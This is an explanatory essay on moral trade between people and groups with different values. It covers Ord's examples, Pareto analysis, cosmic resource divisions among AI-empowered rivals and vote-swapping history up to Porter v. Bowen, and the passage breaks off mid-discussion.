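# Moral trade between groups with different values as a basis for peaceful coexistence

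## What moral trade is and why it is proposed as a way to live with disagreement

Moral trade is exchange between people whose moral views differ. Each side gives up something it cares about less for something it cares about more, so both judge the result better. Ord (2015) introduced the idea to philosophers in *Moral Trade* as a way for people with conflicting views to cooperate. Writers on the long-term future have since suggested that rival groups, each with advanced AI, might use such trades to share a world without first agreeing about what is good.

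Ord's opening example is a deal between two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of animal suffering in the meat industry. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to charities that fight global poverty, and he eats meat mostly because it is convenient. He is a contractualist, someone who grounds morality in principles that people could justify to one another, and he doesn't think animals count morally. Each wishes the other would do more, so they agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will start giving 1 percent of her income to the poor. Either can end the deal at any time, and they check in with each other once a year.

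Paul loses a little convenience, but several hundred dollars a year now go to fighting poverty, which he thinks is well worth it. Victoria already cared somewhat about poverty and used to give about $100 a year, but she would never have given 1 percent of her income for that cause alone. In return for her donation, Paul is now a vegetarian too, which roughly doubles what she does for animals.

Paul is merely indifferent to Victoria's cause, but in Ord's other case, Rebecca and Christopher oppose each other. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity fighting a gun control bill before Congress, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a charity supporting it. An onlooker points out that the two gifts would cancel out. Rebecca and Christopher both think well of Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, and would rather give it $2,000 than spend $1,000 on each side to no effect, so they send all the money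 to Oxfam.

The gifts do not have to cancel exactly. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, the pair could still redirect $1,000 each, leaving $9,000 for his campaign. They also do not have to agree on the facts. Suppose each believes that a dollar to their own side does twice as much as a dollar to the other. Rebecca then values the two planned $1,000 gifts at a net $500 to her cause, because Christopher's gift undoes only half of hers, and Christopher likewise values them at a net $500 to his. Each compares that $500 with $2,000 for Oxfam, so the deal is attractive to anyone who thinks a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar to their own campaign.

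### What counts as moral trade

Ord defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". It is pure when both parties see the result as morally better, and mixed otherwise. Both opening examples are pure by this definition, although Victoria and Paul each make a small personal sacrifice. If Victoria paid strangers to stop eating meat, the trade would be mixed, because she would gain morally while they would gain money. Ord suggests that ordinary charity work often has this form, with a donor paying an employee to do good that the employee would not otherwise have done.

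Whether an exchange counts as moral trade depends on what makes it possible. If the directors of two charities swap a car for a website redesign, they may have different moral views and both think the swap makes the world better. Ord still counts this as regular trade, because the swap works because one charity needs a car and the other a website. His formal definition also excludes bargains between one person's competing motives, which he calls a kind of intrapersonal moral trade. For example, Alex longs to fly from Boston to Paris but worries about the climate, so he flies and pays to offset twice the carbon. This satisfies both his wish and his conscience better than staying at home would.

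He does include people who hold the same theory but are in different positions. If Mary and Susan both believe that one's own family comes first, Mary will favour her family and Susan hers, so they may have something to exchange.

Economics already covers moral trade in principle, because its notion of a preference includes moral preferences as well as tastes. Yet Ord observes that people hardly ever trade on differences in moral views, though they trade on differences in taste everywhere, and that almost no institutions exist to help them make moral trades.

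### The default, the Pareto improvement and the surplus

Ord represents a possible moral trade as points on a graph. Each point is something the two parties could do, separately or together. The vertical axis shows how choiceworthy the option is on the first party's moral view, and the horizontal axis shows the same for the second party's. One point is the default, which is what happens if they make no deal. The scores below are illustrative, not Ord's own.

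| Option | First party's view | Second party's view | What becomes of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 4 | Happens if there is no deal |
| A | 9 | 2 | The second party refuses |
| B | 7 | 5 | Both could accept |
| C | 5 | 7 | Both could accept |
| D | 1 | 9 | The first party refuses |
| E | 5 | 5 | Both could accept, but B and C are better |

A Pareto improvement is a change that at least one party considers better and none considers worse. Moving from the default to B, C or E is a Pareto improvement. Moving to A is not, because the second party would drop from 4 to 2. An option is Pareto optimal when no Pareto improvement on it exists. Here, A, B, C and D are all Pareto optimal. Free trade can reach only options that leave neither side below the default, so a neutral onlooker would hope for B or C, which meet this condition and are Pareto optimal.

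A party's moral surplus is how much better an agreed option is than the default, in that party's own view. At B the first party's surplus is 3 and the second party's is 1; at C the figures are reversed. If they settle on E, each gets a surplus of 1, even though B would give the first party two points more and the second party no less. Ord notes that hard bargaining can waste much of the available surplus in this way.

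Sorting options into better and worse requires only that each view can rank them, but comparing the sizes of surpluses also requires that differences between scores mean something within a view. The analysis does not put the two views on a common scale, so it gives no basis for saying that the first party's 3 points at B outweigh the second party's 1. The graph also leaves out everyone outside the deal, so a trade can be a Pareto improvement for its parties and still make the world worse in a bystander's view.

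### Why different moral theories allow it

Ord argues that each of the main families of ethical theory leaves room for moral trade. A serious moral view might seem to forbid it, because a person who trades helps to bring about something they may not believe in.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, have the least difficulty with moral trade. Most of them do not care who produces a good result, so an animal spared by Paul counts as much as one spared by Victoria. But where nothing enforces a deal and no reputation is at stake, most forms of consequentialism imply that they should break it once they have what they wanted.

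Deontologists judge acts by duties and prohibitions, so they cannot agree to a trade that requires them to do something they consider forbidden, but neither of Ord's examples does. A deontologist may still value the trade less, because she thinks it far more important that she herself abstain from meat than that Paul does. But if she abstains because inflicting suffering on animals is wrong, she presumably also cares somewhat whether others stop inflicting it. Another objection is that a gift to the poor made only as half of a bargain may have little moral worth. Ord replies that persuading someone to give may itself have moral worth, and that it would be odd to deny that a situation is better when poor people get help. Societies also threaten would-be murderers with prison, and few people object that this gives them the wrong reason not to kill. A deontologist who strictly refuses to lie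 or break promises is also a good trading partner, because she will keep her side of the bargain.

Moral trade seems hardest to justify to virtue ethicists, who start from good character. Abstaining from meat may be compassionate, but it is less clear that paying someone else to abstain is. Ord cites Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, at first perhaps for the wrong reasons. Similarly, Paul might in time become kinder to animals even though he gave up meat as part of a trade. This argument is weaker than the others because it rests on a guess about psychology. If Paul thinks of every meal as his half of a contract, he may only get better at keeping contracts.

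### From two friends to rival powers

States, companies or movements with opposed ideas of the good might go to war over them, and advanced AI would give each of them far more power to act on its ideas. They could fight, argue until they agree, or submit to a single authority. Moral trade is proposed as another option, in which they exchange concessions, each side providing or leaving alone what the other values most, while they continue to think about their values. The result would be what the political philosopher John Rawls called a modus vivendi, a peace that each side keeps because it serves its own aims.

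*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI, presents the most ambitious version of moral trade. If most people want a common-sense utopia of flourishing human lives, and a minority are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would then get a future close to the best it can conceive. The essay is mainly about how good the future could be, rather than about peace. It argues that if only a narrow range of futures is very good, people are most likely to reach one through partial moral agreement combined with trade. It also predicts that AI will help, with AI delegates searching for deals on people's behalf and superintelligent systems making contracts that nobody can break.

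Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that waiting will bring moral agreement. People with different worldviews now agree that health and wealth are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement may disappear once everyone has plenty and turns to what they want for its own sake. Some present agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 after heavy pressure from the US government. And people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may move further apart as they do more.

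Someone who believes in objective moral truth will object that something does draw the walkers to the same place. Forethought replies that the true morality, if there is one, might strike most people as so alien that they would decline to follow it even after learning what it was. That seems a good reason not to count on agreement, though it falls well short of showing that agreement won't come. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) goes further and treats the convergence of rational people as an optional axiom, like the parallel postulate in geometry, which one can drop and still have a consistent system. It borrows an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, describing social progress as sewing a large quilt in many colours.

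*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum post from March 2026, argues that even two rival systems might allow comparison, healthy competition and moral trade. A commenter, OscarD, replied that war, threats and a wasteful race for space were also possible. He preferred that the United States and China build one superintelligence together, aligned to "the good". His worry is fair, but his proposal requires the two governments to settle many of their disagreements before they start.

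Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, doubt that the future needs a new scheme. They argue that markets under democratic government can handle lasting disagreement, as they handled industrialisation, and that the initial distribution of resources need not determine the final one, because owners trade. Much of this fits with moral trade, which is a kind of market exchange. The dispute is over how much ordinary institutions will achieve on their own. Ord found hardly any market for moral trade in rich democracies, and Forethought points out that a majority can vote to ban things that it has little use for but a minority treasures. Goldstein and Salib can answer that democracy is good at accommodating such differences, and that elaborate plans for the far future may turn illiberal when someone has to carry them out.

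One plan they have in mind is the "long reflection", where reflection means the continuing process by which people or groups examine and revise their values. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) includes a description by the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, of a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value before it does anything irrevocable, such as spreading to the stars. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes something looser, an intermediate state from which society could still reach a very good future without yet knowing which one. Its provisional list of what such a society would need includes avoiding war and reaping gains from trade.

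A small group that used AI to seize power and entrench itself would risk causing lock-in, an event after which some values or institutions can no longer be changed. A careless permanent treaty carries the same risk. Trade also needs more than one party with something to offer. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates from simple models that the best number of powerholders for reaching a near-best future is between 10,000 and a million. Its author thinks the number is probably higher, says the estimates depend heavily on guesswork, and accepts that more varied values among powerholders also make conflict more likely.

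Victoria and Paul easily meet conditions that rival powers would have to work to meet. Both friends can gain from a trade, whereas two groups that want the same galaxies for incompatible ends may find no trade that benefits both. Both are willing to bargain, though many people would be offended by the idea of selling a moral duty. They accept a price of 1 percent, but 3 percent might also have left both better off, and stronger parties will push for a larger share of the gains. Paul did not threaten to eat twice as much meat unless Victoria paid him, and rival powers would also have to refrain from such threats. The friends need only ask each other once a year to be satisfied that the other is keeping the deal and would not have done the same without it; strangers would need better evidence of both. Either friend can walk away without much harm to the other, but a group that has given up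 its weapons has to know that its partner will still keep its word after growing stronger. Paul may also come to believe that animals matter, and then wonder why Victoria should pay him to do what he now considers his duty. Groups that are still reflecting on their values will change their minds about larger things than meat, so their deals have to hold through such changes.

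## Where the gains come from and when there are none

Whether some arrangement is better than the default on both parties' views depends more on how the views differ than on how much. Rebecca and Christopher disagreed almost completely about guns, but they could still trade because they both valued Oxfam's work.

### Caring about different things

In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Pelc describes a vegetarian who meets an advocate of open-source software, which anyone may inspect and modify. The advocate objects to proprietary software as strongly as the vegetarian objects to eating animals. But he cares little about what he eats, and she cares little about what software she uses, so he gives up meat for a year in exchange for her giving up proprietary software.

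Pelc explains the gain by comparative advantage, the principle that countries do well to specialise in whatever requires them to give up the least of other things. The vegetarian gives up little by using open-source software for a year because she has no moral stake in it. If she thinks his year without meat is worth ten times what she gives up by using unfamiliar software, and he thinks her year of open-source software is worth five times what he gives up by not eating meat, both gain. Nobody has to measure her convictions against his, because each ratio compares two things within one person's view. For the same reason, someone who feels strongly about everything can trade with someone who is lukewarm about everything, provided they rank the issues differently.

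Priorities can also differ within what looks like a single issue. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, a race whose winner can impose its values on everything within reach. The ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while the welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most habitats disappear. If each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

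The welfarists could instead propose to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robots or simulations that do not suffer. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists might value this outcome at 60 percent of a total victory. Each side would then be guaranteed 60 percent of the value of total victory, instead of an expected 50 percent.

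The figures are assumed, but the pattern is general. On a graph of how well each side does, the gambles between total victory and total defeat lie on a straight line. The compromises lie on a curve that bulges out beyond that line, because each side can start by conceding what matters least to it and most to the other. If the two sides valued every animal in exactly opposite ways, the curve would flatten into the line, and a compromise would be no better than the gamble except that it would avoid the losses from fighting.

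### Cancelling opposed efforts

Ord's calculation for the gun-control donors extends to any degree of partisanship. If each donor believes that a dollar to their own side does *k* times as much as a dollar to the other, the two $1,000 gifts are worth a net $1,000 × (1 − 1/*k*) to their cause. The trade sends $2,000 to Oxfam instead, so it is better by a donor's own values whenever a dollar to Oxfam is worth more than ½ × (1 − 1/*k*) of a dollar to the campaign. This threshold is 0.25 in the gun-control example, where *k* = 2, and 0.45 when *k* = 10. It never rises above one half, even for a donor who thinks the other side's money achieves nothing, because the trade also sends the opponent's $1,000 to a cause that both respect.

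Donors to opposing causes can cancel their donations at unequal rates. Ord suggests that each donor could name a rate, such as giving up $1 for every $0.80 the other side gives up. An exchange could pair that donor with an opponent who insists on removing $1.25 for each dollar he gives up. The only donors left unmatched would be those who demand the most favorable rates and the surplus supporters of the more popular cause.

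Pelc models a deal of this kind. A Democrat and a Republican each have $100 to give to their own party or to a public park. Each values a dollar to their own party at γ, a dollar to the other party at −γ, and a dollar to the park at α. If both give to their parties, each scores zero. If both give to the park, each scores 200α. But someone who gives to their party while the other gives to the park scores 100γ + 100α, which is more than 200α whenever γ is larger than α. When γ is smaller than α, both prefer the park anyway, so in this model people need a deal only when they would be tempted to break it.

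Pelc concludes that stronger partisans will find the deal less attractive. His equations don't quite support this, since a kept deal is worth 200α, compared with zero without a deal, regardless of γ. Stronger feelings increase the temptation to cheat and the loss if the other side cheats, but they don't change the gain from a kept deal. Pelc's result also requires Ord's assumption that each donor thinks their own side's money works better. Donors then no longer believe that the gifts cancel out, and a larger γ makes the campaign harder to give up.

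People rarely cancel opposing donations, even though doing so is easy to justify. Tomasik offers several explanations. Each side may be overconfident about its own effectiveness, or may want to look confident, and the weaker side may not want to admit its weakness by accepting a rate other than one to one. The two sides' efforts may also not be true opposites. Planned Parenthood both serves patients and lobbies, so a gift to a pro-life group does not undo a gift to Planned Parenthood. Finally, some people give to show which side they are on, and sending the money to Oxfam would not show that.

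Ord expects the side benefits of opposed charities to be small compared with what a compromise charity could do with the money. That seems right for attack advertisements but is less clear for clinics. Tomasik also points out that two groups that argue openly and honestly against each other leave the public better informed. They may reasonably want to continue even if neither wins more support. Rival powers that arm against each other have a stronger reason to cancel their efforts, but doing so is also riskier, because a side that cancels more than its opponent becomes vulnerable to attack.

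### One value, weighted differently

Two parties can share a value and still trade if one of them gives it more weight. Norway and other rich countries pay into the Amazon Fund, which compensates Brazilian farmers who would otherwise profit from clearing forest. Pelc observes that Brazilians may care about the rainforest too, but in a poorer country preservation competes with more urgent needs. At the margin, Norway values preservation more, relative to money, than Brazil does. Pelc expects such payments to be worthwhile until that difference disappears.

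If the money relieves poverty, both sides may regard the result as morally better. The case still fits Ord's definition awkwardly. If Norwegians and Brazilians hold the same moral view and differ only in wealth, the difference in wealth makes the exchange possible, and it looks more like the two charities' swap of a car for a website. The gain would also shrink as Brazil grew richer, so very wealthy societies should not expect much from this kind of exchange.

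Moral concern that spreads across borders can create trades of this kind. While Norwegians care only about working conditions in Norway, they are content to buy cheap goods made under worse conditions in Brazil, which is ordinary trade. Once they also care about Brazilian workers, they may offer Brazil better access to their market in return for higher labour standards. Pelc interprets many of the social and environmental clauses in modern trade agreements this way. Critics see them as protection for domestic industries, and some clauses probably serve both purposes.

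### Places, times and risks

Groups that divide resources on a cosmic scale may value different parts of them. Suppose that A and B each own half of the nearby resources and half of the distant ones. A places 0.9 of all value in the nearby resources and 0.1 in the distant ones, and B does the reverse. Without a trade, each has half of 0.9 plus half of 0.1, or 0.5. If A takes all the nearby resources and B takes all the distant ones, each has 0.9 from the same total resources. How much they gain depends on how differently they value the two parts.

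| A's weight on nearby resources | B's weight on nearby resources | Each party's score without trade | Each party's score after a good trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | about 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the weights are 0.9 and 0.8, A's best trade is roughly to give up all its distant resources for another 9 percent of the nearby ones, which is barely worth negotiating. When both weights are 0.9, the two scores add up to 1 under every possible division, so any gain for one party is an equal loss for the other.

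Forethought's division of the cosmos gives the Milky Way to the common-sense majority and the rest to the utilitarians. It does better than any deal in the table because the majority's values have sharply diminishing returns. One galaxy of flourishing lives already gives them nearly everything they want, and the utilitarians lose only one galaxy out of a great many.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Fin Moorhouse, who wrote the essay with William MacAskill, describes a person of the majority's type, who needs their own corner of the universe to be as they want it and the rest to contain nothing they find morally repugnant. The second requirement could prevent a bargain, because distance will not help much if the majority regards galaxies full of engineered, blissful minds as an abomination.

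Groups can gain from trade when they value the future differently, just as they can when they value places differently. A group that discounts the future by 3 percent a year values a resource it will receive in a hundred years at about a twentieth of the same resource today. If we ignore investment returns, it should be willing to exchange its later claims for much smaller present ones held by a group that does not discount at all. Different attitudes to risk also make trade possible. Even a very advanced society may be unable to find out whether aliens have already settled some remote galaxy, so a cautious group could sell its claim there to a group more willing to take the risk.

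Forethought expects these reasons for trade to survive technological progress, along with different preferences for natural resources. Some groups may want rocky planets to live on, while others may want to leave beautiful regions untouched. Trades based on different forecasts are less likely to last. Much of today's stock trading happens because investors disagree about what will happen, and superintelligent advice would probably make their forecasts more alike.

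### Hybrid goods

Suppose now that A and B value all regions equally but want to use them for different things, and each considers the other's use worthless. Suppose also that both hold linear views, meaning that each further unit of resources adds as much value as the one before. Each owns half and scores 0.5, and swapping regions changes nothing. They can gain only from a hybrid good, a use of resources that scores highly on both moral views. Forethought's example is a society whose members are very blissful and very wise, which might satisfy both people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom.

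If A and B devote everything to the hybrid good, it has to score above 0.5 on both views to beat the default. They can also gain from less balanced hybrids. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a hedonist and a lover of freedom who each control a galaxy. Each could adjust their own society to suit the other a little, while giving up little by their own values. Say the hedonist's galaxy ends up 95 percent as good as it could be for pleasure and 30 percent as good as it could be for freedom, while the other galaxy has the reverse scores. Each person then gets half of 0.95 plus half of 0.30, which is 0.625, even though neither galaxy scores above 0.5 on both views. When views are linear and resources are divisible, a hybrid can benefit both sides if its two scores add up to more than 1.

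A settlement made before anyone expands into space could take either form: the factions could each take a different region, or they could agree on one compromise payload and spread it everywhere. With a common payload, nobody gains by colonising more than their share. But such a payload is a hybrid good, so it is worth having only if the factions can find one that scores well enough. Tomasik thinks the easiest time to make a settlement is before the first self-replicating probes leave, because even light would take some 110 million years to cross the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

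### Views that leave little to trade

Forethought doubts that trade would achieve much among people whose views are linear and do not discount the future. People with linear views always want more resources, so they would not settle for the Milky Way while others take the rest. Those who do not discount have no reason to trade later resources for earlier ones. Someone who values each additional galaxy as much as the last will accept a fair gamble on galaxies, so there is little room to trade risk. If they are also impartial, they do not care where anything is, which leaves hybrid goods as the main source of gains.

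Hybrid goods fail if each side's aim is very specific. Two people might both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If each thinks a different pattern of computation gives the greatest possible pleasure, any pattern between the two may be nearly worthless to both. Their scores for it would add up to far less than 1, and each person would do better to keep their half of the resources and build what they want.

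Groups that nearly agree can therefore have less room for trade than groups that differ sharply. Forethought illustrates this with Annie and Bob, who both think spiritual worship is what matters but worship different deities, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob both believe that a single act can't worship two deities, so no hybrid form of worship would satisfy them both, and each temple built for one deity means one fewer for the other. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who wants forests and doesn't object to temples.

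Linear values alone do not rule out trade. A and B in the table both value resources linearly, and they gain a great deal when their weights differ. Trade is difficult when people want the same resources, value them alike, and have exact and incompatible plans for them. Few people hold such views about the cosmos today, but Forethought gives two reasons why more people may do so later. Reflection with the help of superintelligent AI might lead people towards linear views, and great wealth will satisfy their other wants first, leaving each further unit for whatever they can never have enough of. Someone who would settle for a comfortable share now may be much harder to satisfy after becoming a billion times richer, so some bargains may be easier to strike early.

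### How large the gains could be

Ord doubts that moral trade could match ordinary trade, which made cities and technology possible. He reasons that one kind of trade may be enough to get the main benefits, and that moral trade is harder to do on trust. He still thinks the gains could be large, since charities with opposing aims have budgets of billions of dollars a year.

Forethought's 2025 essay describes the potential gains as enormous, but its 2026 paper is more sceptical about gains from hybrid goods. If two parties have linear views and equal shares of resources, each starts with half the value it would get from controlling everything, so even a near-perfect hybrid can at most double what each has. A hundredfold gain would require a single use of resources that was nearly ideal on a hundred different views, and the paper argues that one is unlikely to exist in most cases. Doubling would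 still be an extraordinary result for two rival powers, but most pairs of views would fall well short of that limit.

The paper finds larger gains when people cooperate on something they all value. For example, a million people might each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values a little, such as flourishing civilisations. To each owner, a galaxy of their own simulations is worth 1 and a galaxy of the shared good is worth 0.001. If they act separately, they all build simulations, and each gets a value of 1. If they all switch, each gets a value of 1,000 from the million galaxies of the shared good. The paper calls such shared goods moral public goods, because people want them to exist for moral reasons and benefit from them no matter who provides them. Oxfam serves as the moral public good in the deal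 between Rebecca and Christopher.

This helps a large society much more than it helps two hostile powers. Participants gain from the deal only if their number exceeds the ratio of the private good's value to the shared good's value, which here is 1,000. Two powers with these preferences would each give up a galaxy worth 1 and receive two galaxies of the shared good, worth 0.002 together. In another version of the paper's example, people value their own simulations five billion times as much as the shared good, so the deal needs at least five billion participants.

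When there are many owners, each prefers to let the others contribute, because an owner who keeps building simulations while everyone else contributes scores about 1,001 instead of 1,000. The paper finds that voluntary contracts are surprisingly poor at preventing this, even with superintelligent help. Its main solution is government taxation, which is not available to rival powers because they have no government above them. The calculation also assumes that people will devote more of their income to the shared good when a deal makes it cheaper, but many people today behave as if they devote a fixed share to each kind of good whatever it costs. If people's values have nothing in common, they have no shared good to fund.

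### Choices that cannot be divided

Everything so far assumes that the parties can split resources or mix their uses, but sometimes they have to choose one thing or the other. In Ord's example, two people plan to spend Sunday afternoon on separate moral projects. They would get much more done by working together, but each would slightly rather work alone on their own project than join the other's.

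Suppose two people each score 5 by working separately. Teaming up on the first person's project gives the first 9 and the second 4, and teaming up on the second's gives the reverse. Each joint project leaves one person worse off than working separately, so neither is acceptable to both. If the chance came up every week, they could take turns. If it comes only once, they can toss a coin, which gives each an expected score of 6.5. Any lottery that gives the first person's project between a 20 and an 80 percent chance leaves neither worse off in expectation than working separately.

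A side payment may do better. Suppose they team up on the first person's project, and in return the first person moves some charitable donations to a charity that the second prefers. If the second gains two points for every point the first gives up, then giving up 1.5 points brings them to 7.5 and 7, so both do better than with the coin. Ord argues that payments will nearly always beat lotteries, because the exchange rate is the same whichever project they start from. Unless that rate happens to match the trade-off between the projects, payments from one of the two starting points will improve on every lottery. He has the parties pay through their charities to keep the trade purely moral, which may also have a practical benefit. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up a sacred value tends to make them less willing, while they are more open to doing so if the other side concedes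 something it holds sacred.

Lotteries may be the only option for people who dislike sharing for its own sake. Tomasik imagines an agent who thinks that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. An even chance of getting all the matter M in the reachable universe is then worth M²/2, whereas half of it for certain is worth only M²/4. He thinks such agents are rare, but two of them would refuse to divide the universe. A fair lottery would give each the same even chance as a fight, without the destruction. The main difficulty would be getting the loser to accept the result.

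### Polarisation, and whether agreement would be better

The vegetarian and the software advocate can trade because each is indifferent to the other's cause. Pelc argues that political polarisation destroys this indifference, because it links separate questions as well as moving people further apart on each one. Someone's party comes to predict their views on religion, climate and vaccines, and people who could once have traded across two issues become opponents on both. Even cancelling becomes harder, because the two sides need a neutral cause to receive the money. Pelc searched a large American social survey for topics with little connection to party and chose public health, animal welfare and conservation. Most of the Americans he later questioned said they would accept a deal that used one of these causes. Rival powers that each have an ideology covering every question might find fewer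 neutral causes.

Pelc also argues that moral trade is always second best. People who like different berries are glad their tastes differ, because trade gets each of them more of their favourite. People with moral convictions think that those who disagree are wrong, and would rather everyone shared their beliefs than trade on even the best terms. The table of resources partly supports this. A can reach 0.9 by trading with B, but would reach 1 if B adopted A's values and used its half accordingly. Pelc describes one case in which trade does as well as full agreement. If each person cared about a single pet issue and nothing else, frictionless trade would get everyone to conform on everyone else's issue.

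He therefore recommends first bringing beliefs as close together as possible, then trading over any remaining disagreement. This is sound advice for a society that can argue freely, but it is less useful to two powers that each want the other to change its beliefs, because the agreement one prefers is the one the other most wants to avoid.

The claim also depends on what kind of values people hold. Pelc considers a Jewish and a Christian employee who swap shifts so that each can keep their own holy days. Neither wants the other to change religion, and if one did convert, they would both want the same days off. Pelc does not count this as moral trade, because neither cares how the other behaves. Ord's broader definition covers Mary and Susan, who each put their own family first. Sharing this belief does not remove the conflict between them. Similarly, two nations that both believe a government's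 first duty is to its own people may go to war over the same river because of that belief.

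## Moral trades that have been tried and whether people accept them

In 2015, Ord found almost no institutions for moral trade. American voters had by then been making one kind of moral trade for fifteen years, through websites that activists put together in the last weeks of presidential campaigns.

### Swapping votes

Almost every US state gives all its votes in the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the president, to the candidate who comes first in that state. Votes for a minor candidate can therefore decide who wins a closely fought state, but in a safe state they affect only the national totals. In 2000, many supporters of Ralph Nader, the Green Party's candidate, preferred the Democrat, Al Gore, to the Republican, George W. Bush. They also wanted Nader to reach 5 percent of the national vote, which would have qualified his party for federal funding. A Nader supporter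 in Florida could pursue both aims by agreeing to vote for Gore if a Gore supporter in Texas voted for Nader. Nader's national total would stay the same, and Gore would gain a vote in a state he might win.

The vote swap is a moral trade by Ord's definition, at least when the voters' reasons are moral ones. It depends partly on where the voters live, so one might class it with the two charities' exchange of a car for a website. But it also depends on the voters wanting different things. The Texan may care nothing for the Greens, and the Floridian may refuse to vote for Gore unless the Greens get something in return, so they have to bargain. Two voters who wanted exactly the same things would simply agree on who should vote for whom.

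The first large vote-trading site opened on October 1, 2000, and Worley (2001), in *Nader's Traders vs. State Regulators*, describes what followed. On October 23 a graduate student, Jeff Cardille, launched Nader Trader, which had no matching system but urged swing-state readers to find a Gore-voting friend in a Bush state. A day later the law professor Jamin Raskin proposed in the online magazine *Slate* that a site could pair strangers automatically, and several sites were doing so within about a week. One of them, voteswap2000.com, matched 5,041 people in four days, according to Fisher (2007), in *Porter v. Bowen*, the appeals court opinion on whether states could shut such sites down. The Daily Universe's *Citizens trade votes online* (2004) reported that 36,000 people registered across the sites. Because ballots are secret, nobody knows how many of them voted as they had promised.

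Nader's campaign rejected vote trading. Stacy Malkan, a campaign representative, said that "a vote for the lesser of two evils is still a vote for evil". Voters could still trade because they didn't need the party's permission. If a deal required a whole state or movement to act, its members would not have that freedom. Leaders who saw compromise as complicity could refuse for everyone, including members who would have accepted.

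When vote swapping returned in 2004, on a site called VotePair, far more people wanted one side of the trade than the other. A blog post, *One reason votepair.org hasn't paired many voters*, counted 2,300 pairs and 19,700 people still waiting, mostly supporters of the Democrat, John Kerry. Swing-state voters who favoured a minor party were scarce, and in 2024 they got better terms. Votebeat's *Vote-swapping returned in 2024 amid protest movement* (2024) describes Swap Your Vote, a project for voters who opposed Donald Trump but objected to Kamala Harris's position on the war in Gaza. It offered two protest votes in safe states for each vote for Harris in a swing state. Rae Abileah, who launched it, said that swing-state voters had asked for the double rate because voting for Harris was a heavy thing to ask of them. She explained the rate as recognition of a moral burden, though scarcity alone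 might have produced it.

Her team counted about 15,000 matched people. Fortune (2016) reported that a co-founder of the site Trump Traders claimed 40,000 on the eve of the 2016 election. A smaller platform that year, Make Mine Count, matched 610 of the 2,319 people who opened accounts, according to one of its volunteers in *Vote Pairing is a Cost-Effective Political Intervention*. All these figures come from people who ran or helped the projects, and being matched means only that people were introduced to each other.

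The swappers' candidates still lost. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, and Trump won every swing state in 2024. A swap can still be worthwhile when the candidate loses, since it offers only a slightly better chance of the result the swapper wants. Few people swapped, partly because the sites started so late. Swap Your Vote was fully up and running only about two weeks before election day. An environmental activist in Arizona told Votebeat that many of the friends he contacted about it had already voted.

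### Porter v. Bowen

On October 30, 2000, California's Secretary of State, Bill Jones, wrote to the owners of voteswap2000.com that their site was "engaged in criminal activity" and threatened to prosecute them. They switched off the matching immediately. The owners of a similar site, votexchange2000.com, did the same when they heard about the letter. Founders of both sites sued, along with two voters who had wanted to use them. Nearly seven years later, a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ruled in their favour.

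Jones had treated vote swapping as a corruption of the voting process, much like vote buying. The judges distinguished the two because swappers, unlike people who sell their votes, get no money, only a slightly higher chance of the election result they want. Swappers also express a view about the candidates and about winner-take-all elections. The judges therefore held that the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, protects the matching systems, the conversations between matched voters and the agreements they reach.

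A state may still restrict protected activity if it has a weighty reason and goes no further than necessary. The first of California's three reasons was preventing corruption, but the sites did not involve money, and one told its users not to exchange any. Fraud was a more serious concern, because users could lie about where they lived or promise the same vote to several people. But the state had no evidence that anyone had done so, and could not explain why stronger warnings or identity checks would be inadequate.

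California also said it was protecting the Electoral College. Fisher answered with an imaginary state in which 49 percent of voters support Bush, 48 percent support Gore, and 3 percent support Nader but prefer Gore to Bush. Without swaps, Bush wins the state, even though 51 percent of its voters prefer Gore to him. If all the Nader supporters swap, Gore wins under the same rules.

This ruling permits a pure moral trade of one vote for another. Paying a stranger to vote for the better candidate, which would be a mixed moral trade, remains illegal. But the precedent is not fully secure. In *Porter v. Jones*, Judge Kleinfeld (2008) dissented from the Ninth Circuit's decision not to rehear the case. The Supreme Court has never addressed the question, and the election-law scholar Michael Morley told Votebeat that another court could still treat a promised vote as payment for a vote.

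### Whether the swaps changed any votes

A swing-state voter who agrees to swap might have voted for the major candidate anyway. Coppock (2018), in *A Field Experimental Test of Vote Swapping*, expected this to be the usual case. He reasoned that a swap changes the vote only of someone who would otherwise let Trump win rather than vote for Hillary Clinton, but who would vote for her if a stranger in another state voted for a candidate with no chance. Few people, he thought, would meet both conditions, and the rest of those who sign up would already be resigned to voting for Clinton and get the stranger's vote as a bonus.

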